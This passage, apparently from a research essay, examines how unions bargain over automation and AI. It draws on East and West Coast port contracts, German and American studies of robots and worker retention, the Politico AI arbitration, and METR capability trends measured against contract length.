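In August 2025 the union sued the authority and its chief executive, Stephen Edwards, in federal court for interfering with the contract. The union said Virginia had resisted the new terms more than any other port from Maine to Texas, and it asked for a permanent order against further interference. The authority replied that it had no duty to recognise a contract between the union and the company. In February 2026 Judge Jamar K. Walker dismissed the case without prejudice, so the union can file it again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

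According to Chirls, the judge acknowledged the union's account that the cranes were installed without consultation. Judges normally assume a plaintiff's facts are true at this early stage, so the judge was probably not ruling that the union was right. The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026) reported in November that a ship had brought six more rail-mounted cranes to Norfolk. It is unclear whether the union has sued again or what became of its grievances.

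The dispute exposes some gaps in the terms. Employers must complete the procedure before they buy equipment, but if these cranes were part of the 2023 order, as the dates suggest, the port bought them before that rule existed. The audit clause covers technology that "has completed the implementation procedure", so a company could argue that equipment that skipped the procedure is not open to audit, or to the $10,000 a day that follows an audit. I doubt an arbitrator would accept that reading, which would reward the worst offenders.

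The union can also refuse to work for an employer that ignores a final ruling of the joint grievance committees. But management holds half the seats on those committees, which decide by majority vote, and deadlocked cases go to an arbitrator. At Norfolk, the company could lose in arbitration and still argue that someone else owns the cranes.

### The West Coast's right to automate

West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which accepted labour-saving machinery in 1960. In 2002, after a ten-day shutdown and a court order that reopened the ports, the union agreed to scanners, GPS trackers and software that reads container numbers. Nearly 90% of those who voted approved the contract.

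The 2008 contract went much further, recognising that "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" necessarily displace longshore work and workers. In exchange, the union won the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment, which the contract called the "functional equivalent" of the work it replaced. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019), in which the West Coast employers defended their rights before Los Angeles port officials, quotes an arbitrator who called this the "quid pro quo". An employer should try to discuss major changes with the union beforehand, and either side can ask a joint committee to review the staffing, but the union may not interfere with the introduction of the machines.

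The employers have used their right to automate mainly in southern California. At the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles and at Long Beach Container Terminal, driverless trucks and cranes have replaced human operators. A third project followed at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, which belongs to the shipping group Maersk. The union's Los Angeles local fought that project in 2019 by appealing against a coastal permit. The employers called the appeal an "end-run" around the contract, and pointed out that in arbitration the ILWU had never disputed their right to automate.

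The ILWU contract covers 29 ports, so most of the West Coast has not followed these terminals even though the contract allows it. Cost is one likely reason. LaRocco reports that John Nardi, who heads the port employers' association for New York and New Jersey, has spoken of the enormous expense of automation. It is also uncertain whether the machines are faster. The ILA, which has an interest in opposing automation, says automated terminals consistently lag behind in productivity, but Brice also describes the results as mixed. The East Coast's ban on full automation may therefore be preventing less than either side suggests, at least until the equipment gets cheaper or better.

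The two unions and the employers disagree about whether automation has reduced jobs. According to S&P Global, the ILA blames automated terminals at the two southern California ports, including Pier 400, for the loss of about 600 jobs. Maersk responded with figures showing growth in the number of longshore workers there who were paid for at least one hour, a measure that counts someone who worked a single shift the same as someone who worked all year. The Pacific Maritime Association reports that longshore jobs at the two ports rose by more than 60% between 2002 and about 2018, but its figure includes conventional terminals and covers a period of strong trade growth. Hundreds of jobs could have been lost at the automated terminals while the total rose.

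The ILA used Pier 400 as a warning in its own campaign. The West Coast deal was more explicit than the East Coast one about displacement, since it stated that people would be displaced and specified what they would get in return. The ILA won better terms on the equipment itself. It kept driverless terminals out until 2030, won a minimum crew for new yard cranes, and kept the right to repair any new machines.

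### How each side judged the deal

At the signing, Daggett said the contract gave members "full protection against automation", according to the ILA's *International Longshoremen’s Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025). In its annual report, the employers' group USMX described the same terms as "a framework for implementing technologies that will modernize East and Gulf Coast ports". Daggett's claim is roughly true of driverless terminals and clerks' work. For yard cranes, the employers' description is closer to the contract's text. Brian Lynch, a lawyer quoted in Fortune, thought the contract "opens the door a little more" to automation.

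The left-wing magazine Labor Notes credited the union with keeping out the more extreme automation found elsewhere, but expected semi-automation to keep spreading. It noted that Virginia already had 116 semi-automated cranes before the new order. Some dockworkers told the magazine anonymously that they had been given little information or say. Still, they expected the contract to pass, and reactions on social media were overwhelmingly positive. Because the contract also included a 62% raise, the vote does not show how members would have judged the automation terms alone.

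The union failed to win its demand for no semi-automation. In November 2024 it had said that automation, "whether full or semi, replaces jobs", but it then signed a contract that allows new semi-automated cranes. Its position was already weak, because two ports had the cranes and the 2018 contract allowed more whenever the two sides agreed on staffing. A longer strike in January might have won a ban, but it might also have lost the union the sympathy of an incoming president who had the power to seek a court order against it.

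Daggett no longer talks as if the contract settles the matter. "Automation is around the corner, and they are gunning for us," he told delegates in Texas, according to the ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). He urged members to move more containers per hour, because managers had told him this was how to keep machines out, and reminded them that the contract was costing the employers "a ton of money". The top wage reached $54 an hour in October 2026 and will reach $63 in 2029. Each raise makes a crane that needs fewer people a better investment, as bargaining theory predicts.

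The bans on driverless equipment and remotely operated ship cranes apply only "during the term" of the contract. Even if most of the old terms carry over while the two sides negotiate the next contract, USMX could argue that their wording makes these bans expire on 30 September 2030. The union would then have to rely on its power to strike to win them back.

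## Whether union members keep their jobs when machines arrive

Maersk and the dockworkers' union could not agree on whether automation had cut jobs at one Los Angeles terminal, partly because each side chose its own count. Economists have used records from thousands of workplaces to examine whether union members keep their jobs when machines arrive. Nearly all of this evidence concerns industrial robots, which have been in factories long enough to be studied.

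The studies measure four outcomes: whether current workers keep their jobs, whether the firm hires new ones, what it pays, and how fast it buys the machines. A union can do well on one and badly on another. For example, the New York printers' guarantee of 1974 greatly helped the printers on its list but did nothing for people who might have joined them later.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

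Unionised and non-union workplaces differ before any machine arrives, so comparing how many workers they keep doesn't show how many jobs the union saved. This is called the selection problem. Unions are more common in large plants, and a large plant may keep more workers anyway because it has more vacancies to move them into. If unionised factories kept 90% of their workers after buying robots and non-union factories kept 80%, plant size could explain some or all of the gap.

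In Germany, a plant's workers can elect a works council, a body with legal rights over dismissals and some other decisions. In 2015 these councils covered 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees, but only 9% in plants with 5 to 50.

Firms that buy robots are unusual too. Acemoglu and co-authors (2025) point out that these firms are typically more productive and often on a different trend before they buy the robots. Adopters may also grow by taking business from rivals, so a researcher who looked only at them could see employment rising while the industry as a whole was losing jobs.

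Robots can also reduce union membership, as Balcázar (2022) found in *Unions and robots* with American data for 2004 to 2014. The proposed reason is that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more by spending time on union activity. If that is right, an area with many robots and few union members may have lost the members because of the robots.

Researchers have partly worked around these problems in several ways, such as matching each worker with a similar one at another plant or using a change in tax law that made union membership cheaper. None of these methods is equivalent to an experiment that assigns unions to workplaces at random.

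### Robots and local jobs in the United States and Germany

Nobody has counted the robots in every American town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, inferred each area's exposure from its industries. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014. For each region r, the predicted increase in robots per worker is

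Σ (s × g), summed over all industries,

where s is the share of the region's workers who were in an industry in 1994 and g is the number of robots which that industry added nationally for each worker it had. If a fifth of a region's workers made cars, and carmakers added 100 robots per thousand workers, the region would get 20 extra robots per thousand workers from cars alone. The average German region got 4.6 from all its industries.

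An industry may buy robots because it is booming, and the boom would hide any job losses the robots cause. Dauth and colleagues therefore predicted German industries' robot purchases from those of the same industries in seven other European countries, which a purely German boom would not affect.

In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had followed similar trends to other areas before then, which makes it less likely that they were already declining. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version, put the local loss at 5.6 jobs per robot but cautioned that net effects are hard to measure.

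In Germany, by contrast, each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but local services, mainly those that sell to other businesses, gained about two, so total employment hardly changed. The estimate for services is much less precise than the one for manufacturing.

These headline figures do not measure how much German unions and works councils contributed to the difference. The gains in services were mostly in regions that installed robots in car plants. Germany exports a lot of cars, so its carmakers could sell the extra output abroad. A country with the same unions and weaker exports might have done worse.

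### Whether current workers keep their jobs

Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers. People who worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to still be at the same plant 20 years later if their region was more exposed to robots. About three quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupation inside the plant, generally to better-paid work with fewer routine tasks. Workers who had to leave for another employer lost earnings.

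To see whether unions mattered, the economists used a household survey to split the regions by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993. The table breaks down the change in manufacturing employment that went with one more robot per thousand workers. The first four rows add up to the last.

| Contribution to the change in manufacturing jobs, in percentage points | More unionised regions | Less unionised regions |
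|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers who stayed at their plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Manufacturing workers who moved to another plant in the sector | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who had not started work by 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Everyone else | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Dauth and colleagues estimate that robots led twice as many workers to stay at their plants in the more unionised regions as in the less unionised ones, and that manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs. These estimates are rough. The gap between the two groups of regions in the estimate for workers who stayed is 0.13, and its standard error is about 0.14 using the more cautious of the paper's two methods and treating the groups as independent. The gap could therefore easily be due to chance. They do not claim that union membership caused the difference, because regions with many members may differ in other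 ways. They treat membership as a stand-in for several kinds of worker protection, including works councils.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, combined a survey of German employers with social security records. They identified plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, and paired each production worker who had already been there for at least two years with a similar worker at a plant that had never used robots. The two workers had the same sex, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay and experience, and either both plants had a works council or neither did. This left 17,721 people in 718 plants.

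At plants that had a council and installed robots, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to still work there three years later than matched workers at plants without robots. There was no such difference where plants had no council. About 12% of workers in the sample left within three years, so 4 points is a sizeable effect. In a plant that installed robots and was of average size for the sample, with about 450 employees, three quarters of them in production, it means about 14 more people staying.

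Whether those 14 people needed the help depends on their age. Younger workers who left found other jobs soon. Workers aged 55 and over did not, and in plants without a council, robots lowered their chance of having any job by about 3 percentage points.

Findeisen and colleagues also ranked plants by how easily they could find replacement staff, and works councils made a difference to retention only in the quarter where hiring was easiest. In the other plants, where recruiting was harder, firms kept their workers with or without a council. This fits unions' argument that workers most need an organisation when employers can easily replace them.

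The study is the best available on this outcome, but something other than the councils may explain its result. Plants with a council tend to be larger, more productive and better paying, and the researchers allowed for size but not necessarily for every other difference. They also had to assume that other changes when the robots arrived, such as new managers or rising orders, were the same in plants with and without a council. A works council also differs from a union in having statutory powers over dismissals, which an American local would have to win in a contract. A similar American plant with an ordinary management-rights clause might therefore show a much smaller effect.

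### Who gets hired afterwards

The workers whom works councils helped to keep their jobs seem to have filled places that would otherwise have gone to new hires. Findeisen and colleagues found that after the robots arrived, total employment was much the same in plants with and without a council, but plants with one made significantly fewer new hires.

*Unions and Automation Risk* used data on individual establishments over time and found that automation can lead them to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but not where there is a union. Huetsch (2024), who compared American local labour markets since 1980, argues that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms shrink by hiring fewer people instead, and may start doing so before they buy the machines. This shifts the harm from older workers to younger ones, and the occupation shrinks faster.

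In *Robots and unions*, Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2023) studied 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. Where union density was higher, an increase in robots went with a larger fall in industrial employment among young people and those with little schooling. As robots spread, unemployment also fell more in countries with low union density. They conclude that robots in strongly unionised countries widen the divide between secure insiders and everyone else. With only 28 countries, it is hard to tell whether strong unions are responsible or the generous benefits and strict dismissal laws that tend to accompany them.

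The German regions in the table above do not fit this story well, because the loss of jobs for new entrants was smaller where unions were stronger. Those figures are imprecise, and they count everyone who entered manufacturing over 20 years, while Findeisen and colleagues looked at hiring in the few years around the purchase. A plant might hire less at first and more later if the robots made it competitive. Still, the regional result is evidence against the claim that unions always protect insiders at the expense of the young.

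If the trade-off is real, it matches the one that unions and employers openly accepted in the port and newspaper settlements and the attrition-only clauses. The statistics suggest that it also occurs in ordinary workplaces, probably without anyone having decided on it.

### What happens to pay

Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils made no difference to the pay of production workers as a whole when robots arrived. But workers in simple manual jobs, whom the robots were most likely to replace, earned about 3.5% more with a council, because their pay held steady while similar workers without one took cuts. Councils cannot bargain over wages, but they can contest an employer's decision to move someone to a lower pay grade. The comparison includes only people who stayed at the plant, so it doesn't cover those who left.

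Parolin (2021), in *Automation, occupational earnings trends, and the moderating role of organized labor*, used records of 3.3 million people and attributed the falling relative pay of machine operators and office clerks in the United States largely to the decline of unions. Economists in recent decades have often blamed technology instead. A companion paper, *Automation and occupational wage trends*, studied bargaining coverage and the relative pay of such jobs across 15 rich countries and the 50 American states.

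Parolin also estimates that if unions had kept their strength, the average routine content of American jobs might have fallen 21% more than it did between 1983 and 2017. Clerks and machine operators would have been better paid, but there would have been fewer of them, as the bargaining models predict.

*Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change* (Kostøl and Svarstad, 2023) finds the same trade-off in Norway and handles selection better. It uses data on every workplace and worker in the country from 2000 to 2014, when the government changed the tax rules for union members. Those changes affected how many people joined but were unrelated to the technology at any particular workplace, so the paper could use them to isolate the effect of unions.

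Kostøl and Svarstad found that unions raised the pay of routine workers, whose jobs were easiest to automate, relative to their colleagues. This reduced employers' demand for routine workers relative to other staff. Unions also affected the mix of jobs in ways that pay did not explain, which the researchers take as some support for the efficient-bargaining model. So there is evidence for both of the economists' bargaining models in a single country. But the study measures the mix of occupations within a workplace. A fall in the share of routine workers could mean that they lost their jobs or that they moved to better ones there, as many of the Germans did.

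### Whether unions slow the machines down

The Norwegian result implies that unions may speed up automation. *Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace*, a summary by the research institute Fafo of its own work, argues that by narrowing pay gaps, unions make it more attractive to replace the lowest-paid workers. Employers usually complain that unions slow automation down.

Belloc, Burdin and Landini studied more than 20,000 European establishments in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023) and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology. An earlier version, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), found the same for software that uses AI. The researchers think representatives encourage practices, such as training, that help workers and machines complement each other. But the data cover a single point in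 time, so they cannot show whether representation came before the technology, and well-run firms may have more of both.

A later paper by Burdin and co-authors offers firmer evidence on a narrower point. In many European countries, workers gain the right to representatives once a firm reaches a certain size, so the paper compares firms just above and below that threshold. Representation increased the use of digital monitoring. Union members may not welcome that, but it suggests that representatives are not much of an obstacle to new software.

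Works councils did not make German plants less likely to buy robots, but they seem to have affected which robots the plants bought. Big, fast machines that have to stand behind a fence made up a share of robots 17 percentage points higher at plants with a council. The share of staff in training was about 5 points higher at these plants before they bought robots, and about 15 points higher around the time of purchase. Their productivity also grew faster afterwards. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that a firm that has to keep its workers will buy a machine only if it saves a lot. These comparisons cover about 190 plants, and the economists present them as descriptive, not causal.

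The strongest evidence on the other side concerns invention. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared American firms where a union narrowly won a recognition election with firms where it narrowly lost. Firms where the union got 51% of the vote are probably similar to those where it got 49%, so any later gap between them is likely due to the union. Three years after the vote, the unionized firms had 8.7% fewer patents, and their patents were 12.5% lower in quality. The paper suggests that these firms spent less on research, their inventors became less productive and some of the good ones left.

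Zhang, in *Managerial incentives and earnings management*, used the same method and found that after a narrow union win, firms increase their reported research spending to make their profits look smaller in negotiations. This is hard to reconcile with a cut in research, although a firm could report more spending and still do less useful work.

In *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, Lee and Mas estimated that new unions voted in between 1961 and 1999 cost shareholders at least $40,500 per unionised worker on average, but almost nothing when the vote was close. A union that barely wins may be too weak to get much in a contract. If so, studies of close votes, including those on patents, are weak evidence about strong unions such as the longshoremen's.

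Evidence from Europe is also less gloomy. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018) found that unionised firms were more likely than their competitors to file patents, though this is only a correlation. Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2021), in *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation*, argue that unions prefer new products, which create work, to new processes, which save labour. The German plants do not support that distinction, because those with and without works councils used robots for much the same purposes.

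Skedinger (2025), in *Comment on Harald Dale-Olsen*, notes that economic theory does not settle whether unions help or harm productivity. He quotes Göran Johansson, a Swedish metalworkers' leader, as saying, "I am not afraid of new technology, I am afraid of old technology." A union in an exporting industry has good reason to share this view.

A call centre's own patents are a poor guide to how soon it will install AI, because it would buy the software from a vendor.

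### From robots to AI

The robot studies agree most that organised workers already in the plant are more likely to stay, and that some people the plant would otherwise have hired lose out. They also agree that organisation helps the pay of workers whose jobs are easiest to automate, but may make those jobs scarcer. They agree least on how organisation affects the speed of adoption, but there is little sign that unions or councils keep robots out.

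AI has so far had its clearest effect on hiring. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. In a study for the Dallas Federal Reserve, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) attribute the fall mainly to fewer people entering these jobs from outside the workforce, not to layoffs.

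*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, first posted in 2025 and since extended to June 2026, also finds no overall loss of jobs in the occupations where AI's abilities have grown most. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. These losses were concentrated among people without a degree and in office and customer service work like the call centre's, not in technical jobs.

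*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of unions. It compares, state by state, the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries with that of older workers and of people in other industries. Young workers' relative employment fell by about 16% overall, and it fell further where union membership was above the median, a gap of roughly 6%. This is consistent with the robot studies if unions protect people who already have jobs and leave firms to cut hiring.

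This comparison is weak evidence, though. Meng and Chen chose it after seeing their main results, and say that it cannot identify bargaining as the cause. When they instead split the states by whether they had "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers covered by a contract avoid paying union fees, the two groups had almost identical results. They also found relative falls of similar size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI, so AI may not be the main cause of the recent fall. And they cite research on Denmark, where most workers belong to a union, that found no early-career decline linked to firms adopting AI.

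Unions cannot have caused most of the hiring slump, because so few of the affected workers are unionized. Employers without union contracts are cutting hiring first, perhaps because it is cheaper and less unpleasant than dismissing people. A clause protecting current staff, which most unions ask for, would therefore do nothing about the hiring slump, the largest effect of AI measured so far.

The robot evidence may also be too optimistic a guide to whether current workers will keep their jobs when AI arrives. German plants mostly kept people by giving them different work, which was possible because robots took over particular tasks and left others to fill. The call centre would have 60 jobs for 300 people, and the firm's other office jobs may be exposed to the same software. Robots also arrived slowly. The regional study covers 20 years, long enough for many workers to retire, whereas a firm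 can extend AI software to a whole department within the term of one union contract.

By contrast, one German result shows that works councils protected jobs most where employers could easily replace their staff. If AI puts many office workers out of work at once, employers will have plenty of applicants, so organisation may make the most difference then too. The German data can't show whether it would do so without the legal power to contest dismissals.

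Better evidence would require records of whom firms hired, replaced and dismissed before and after they adopted AI. Meng and Chen call for data of this kind. The records would also need to show which firms had a union and what its contract said.

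## Whether unions know enough and move fast enough

AI software gives unions less time to prepare than robots did, which leads to the common criticisms that bargaining and arbitration take too long and that contract negotiators do not understand the technology well enough to know what to ask for. Both criticisms could be true of a union whose leaders are honest and willing to fight. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' chief negotiator, partly accepts the first. In Weykamp's *Union Leaders Gear Up to Tackle AI in Future Talks* (2026), he said that the pace of technology is "just extraordinary" and that unions "can't just be reactive".

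### The Politico arbitration

One of the first American arbitration rulings on AI concerned journalists at Politico and E&E News, who belong to a NewsGuild unit called the PEN Guild. They ratified their first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), management must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. The dispute over these terms ran as follows:

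- In August 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic convention, without notifying the union or having anyone edit them. The PEN Guild filed its first grievances that month.
- In October 2024 Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate.
- In March 2025 it launched Report Builder, a tool that wrote branded policy reports for subscribers.
- On 11 July 2025 the case reached an arbitration hearing.
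- On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both tools.
- In May 2026, after months of talks about the remedy, management agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive the summaries.

The remedy came about 21 months after the first grievance. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the grievances over both products to August 2024, but Report Builder went live seven months later, so the fight over that tool probably took closer to 14 months.

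The union acted quickly, complaining in the same month as the first breach, but it then waited eleven months for a hearing, four and a half for a ruling and more than five for a settlement. Management launched the second tool while the complaint about the first was still open, so the grievance did not deter it. Report Builder seems to have stayed on sale until the settlement, even after the arbitrator found it in breach.

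The journalists won on the quality of the tools as well as on procedure. Report Builder had produced reports for subscribers that described *Roe v. Wade* as still law and listed invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025). The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The word "yet" leaves open the possibility that better tools could meet that standard, but Politico would have broken its promise of notice and bargaining even if every report had been accurate.

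It is less clear that the clause saved any jobs. The union did not mention layoffs linked to either tool in its announcements, and its complaints were about accuracy and editorial control. The tools did work that journalists might otherwise have done, so stopping the tools may have protected some jobs later. But the union put its membership at over 270 in December 2025 and over 225 in May 2026. It did not explain the difference, which could reflect layoffs, unfilled vacancies or a new way of counting.

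The ruling also does not keep AI out of the newsroom. Management can still propose other tools. It must give 60 days' notice and bargain over them, but it does not have to reach agreement. Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision but "must adapt quickly", according to Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025). The head of Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns Politico, wants staff to use AI in "all areas of work".

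Arbitration does not have to take this long. The East Coast port contract sets a deadline for each stage, and the actors' union expects disputes over synthetic performers to take about a month. Whether the employer can use the technology during the dispute probably matters more than the deadline. Port employers lose money when the procedure is delayed because they have to finish it before they deploy new equipment, while Politico's management lost nothing because its tool was already running.

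### Waiting for a first contract

A union without a contract has no clause to take to an arbitrator. Newly organised American workers wait an average of 463 days for their first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). *Now It Takes 465 Days to Sign a Union's First Contract* (Combs 2022) found a similar average, 465 days, across 391 contracts signed since 2005. A few very long negotiations raise the average, and the median was 374 days. Just over half of the contracts took a year or more, and 6% took at least three years.

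These figures cover only unions that eventually signed a contract. Some never do, so the average overstates the prospects of a union that has just won its election. By June 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which is meant to speed up bargaining, and the Senate was considering it.

Slow bargaining occasionally helps a union. The PEN Guild formed in 2021 and didn't get a contract until 2024, so its journalists still had no agreement when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If they had settled within the average time, their contract would probably not have covered AI, and management could have launched both tools with much less risk of losing in arbitration.

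### A four-year contract and a 3.6-month doubling

AI can change a great deal while a union contract is in force. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a "time horizon". It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the length of task that a given model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the pace held, a contract of T months would see it grow by a factor of

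2^(T/3.6)

A four-year contract, like the ones Hollywood's writers and actors signed in 2026, would cover 13.3 doublings, or about 10,000-fold growth. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The first two rows of the table use longer-run trends from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 7.5 | about 175 times |
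| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 11.2 | about 2,300 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |

Some of this growth has already happened during a current contract. The horizon was about an hour when the East Coast dockworkers signed theirs in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the dockworkers' contract still had nearly four years to run. Another four years of doubling from 27 hours would bring the horizon to well over a century of one person's work. That figure is only an illustration, partly because nobody could time a person on such a task.

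The pace seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two, partly because few people have attempted the longest tasks.

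The bigger problem is that the horizon doesn't measure jobs. METR's main tasks have answers a computer can check, and AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. When METR tried some of that work by asking models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

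An employer also needs software that succeeds much more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete 80% of the time with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work. However, the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, and Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies.

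Whether the firm can replace 240 people in the call centre depends on how often the software makes mistakes, whether it can reach customers' records, what it costs, and who pays when it gives bad advice. Task length is the wrong measure here because a routine call lasts only a few minutes. When Commonwealth Bank introduced its voice bot in July 2025, the best models could already finish software tasks of more than an hour, but according to the union the bot could not handle the calls.

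Employers also don't always cut staff when AI makes work more productive. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a survey of German companies. Among those that had gained productivity from AI, about 82% used the time saved to improve products and remove errors, 70% reduced overtime, and 40% cut staff. All the companies had works councils, so companies without one might have cut more staff.

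The arithmetic does matter for how unions draft clauses. Negotiators cannot list in year one what software will be able to do in year four, and a clause that names particular products or abilities may be out of date within a year. A clause that applies whenever a tool affects people's duties keeps working as the tools change. It also doesn't have to look as far ahead, because the horizon grows by a factor of only about 1.5 during a 60-day notice period.

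### What negotiators and works councils know

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, a September 2026 paper, lists limited technical expertise among the things that hold unions back, along with falling membership and employers' better information. The OECD has also concluded that "social partners" in Germany, a term that covers employers' associations as well as unions, often lack enough expertise in AI.

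Surveys of union representatives suggest that many unions are still learning about AI. Albrechtsen and Jensen (2026), in *AI in EDU Interim survey findings on collective bargaining*, surveyed 236 representatives of education unions in 40 countries. Their unions were mostly running training, sharing information and writing guidance, and had only begun to bargain over AI. The representatives disagreed about whether AI was a manageable workplace issue or a problem for society as a whole. Most expected it to change teachers' work rather than replace teachers, which may explain why they were in no great hurry to bargain.

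The German survey gives a better idea of the trend, because Krzywdzinski and Wotschack ran it in 2024 and again in 2025. They interviewed managers at 385 companies the first time and 440 the second, and works councillors at more than half of them. Over that year councils gained much better access to information and training on AI, and they did more to build their own expertise. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31.

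That is fast growth from almost nothing, but 31 companies is only 7% of the second sample, and 62% were already using AI in regular operations. Some of the others may rely on general agreements about computer systems, which have also become more common. Even councils that understand AI aren't guaranteed involvement in decisions about it. Some companies involve the council routinely, while in others the two sides fight over how long a pilot lasts, whether the council can bring in outside experts, and how the software monitors performance.

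American evidence is mostly about union members rather than negotiators. In Equitable Growth's survey, members with a contract clause on tracking technology scored about half a point higher on understanding the tools, on a five-point scale, after adjustment for union, sector and background. This may only mean that members who follow the subject are more likely to know what is in their contract.

The survey also found large differences between unions. About 55% of members of the Service Employees International Union reported such a clause, compared with 17% of members of AFSCME, a union of public employees. The samples are small, at 194 and 125 people.

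These surveys recorded training, activity and opinions, but none tested what negotiators know. The results are consistent with unions having started late and now catching up, but they can't show whether a typical negotiator could tell a good AI clause from a bad one.

### Where unions can get expertise

The right to ask employers for information is a useful legal tool for American unions. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), union members had seen machinery leaving their plant, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that the company tell the union about the move without waiting for an arbitrator. An employer's duty to provide information can also cover a software purchase if the information is relevant to bargaining or a grievance. Employers may still resist, as Microsoft did in its talks with ZeniMax's testers.

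Contract language can prevent some of these arguments. A toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers, AFT (2026), quotes an agreement at Heartland that requires the college to give a committee any vendor contract it asks for, along with the software's intended functions, the data it collects and its possible effects on faculty roles. The vendor contract is probably the most valuable of these because it contains the price, which largely determines whether a pay concession can save a job or the union should bargain for severance. A negotiator who doesn't know the price may spend months bargaining for the wrong one.

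A union also has to name the right technology in its request. Jerome Morrison, an officer of a Communications Workers local, says in NABET-CWA's *CWA Tackles Big AI Questions in Recent Webinar* that "AI is too much of a catch-all term". A union might be facing machine learning, software that manages staff, or surveillance, and would want different documents for each. His advice to be specific is sound for information requests, but a very precise definition in the contract itself could leave out the next product. For people who don't know what to ask, AlgorithmWatch's *Guideline for reviewing essential features of AI-based systems for works councils* lists questions for management and explains how to judge the answers.

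Unions can also learn about AI from outside experts. Since 2021, German law has presumed that a works council needs an expert whenever it has to assess AI, and the employer pays. American unions have to find their own expert or share one with management. At Kaiser Permanente, Kochan began briefing the union leaders in the autumn of 2024, months before the AI talks. The briefings prepared them well, but the unions still did not get the early involvement they wanted, because management's objections had nothing to do with how much the unions knew.

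Union members already have much of the expertise their unions need. The Communications Workers' AI committee draws on people who use the technology in call centres, telecoms, journalism and tech, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Shapes the Future of AI at Work with New Principles*. A faculty contract at Oregon State University says members of its joint committee on generative AI should have relevant knowledge or experience. These arrangements cost little, but they work less well for a warehouse or a hotel, where few members are likely to have worked on the software.

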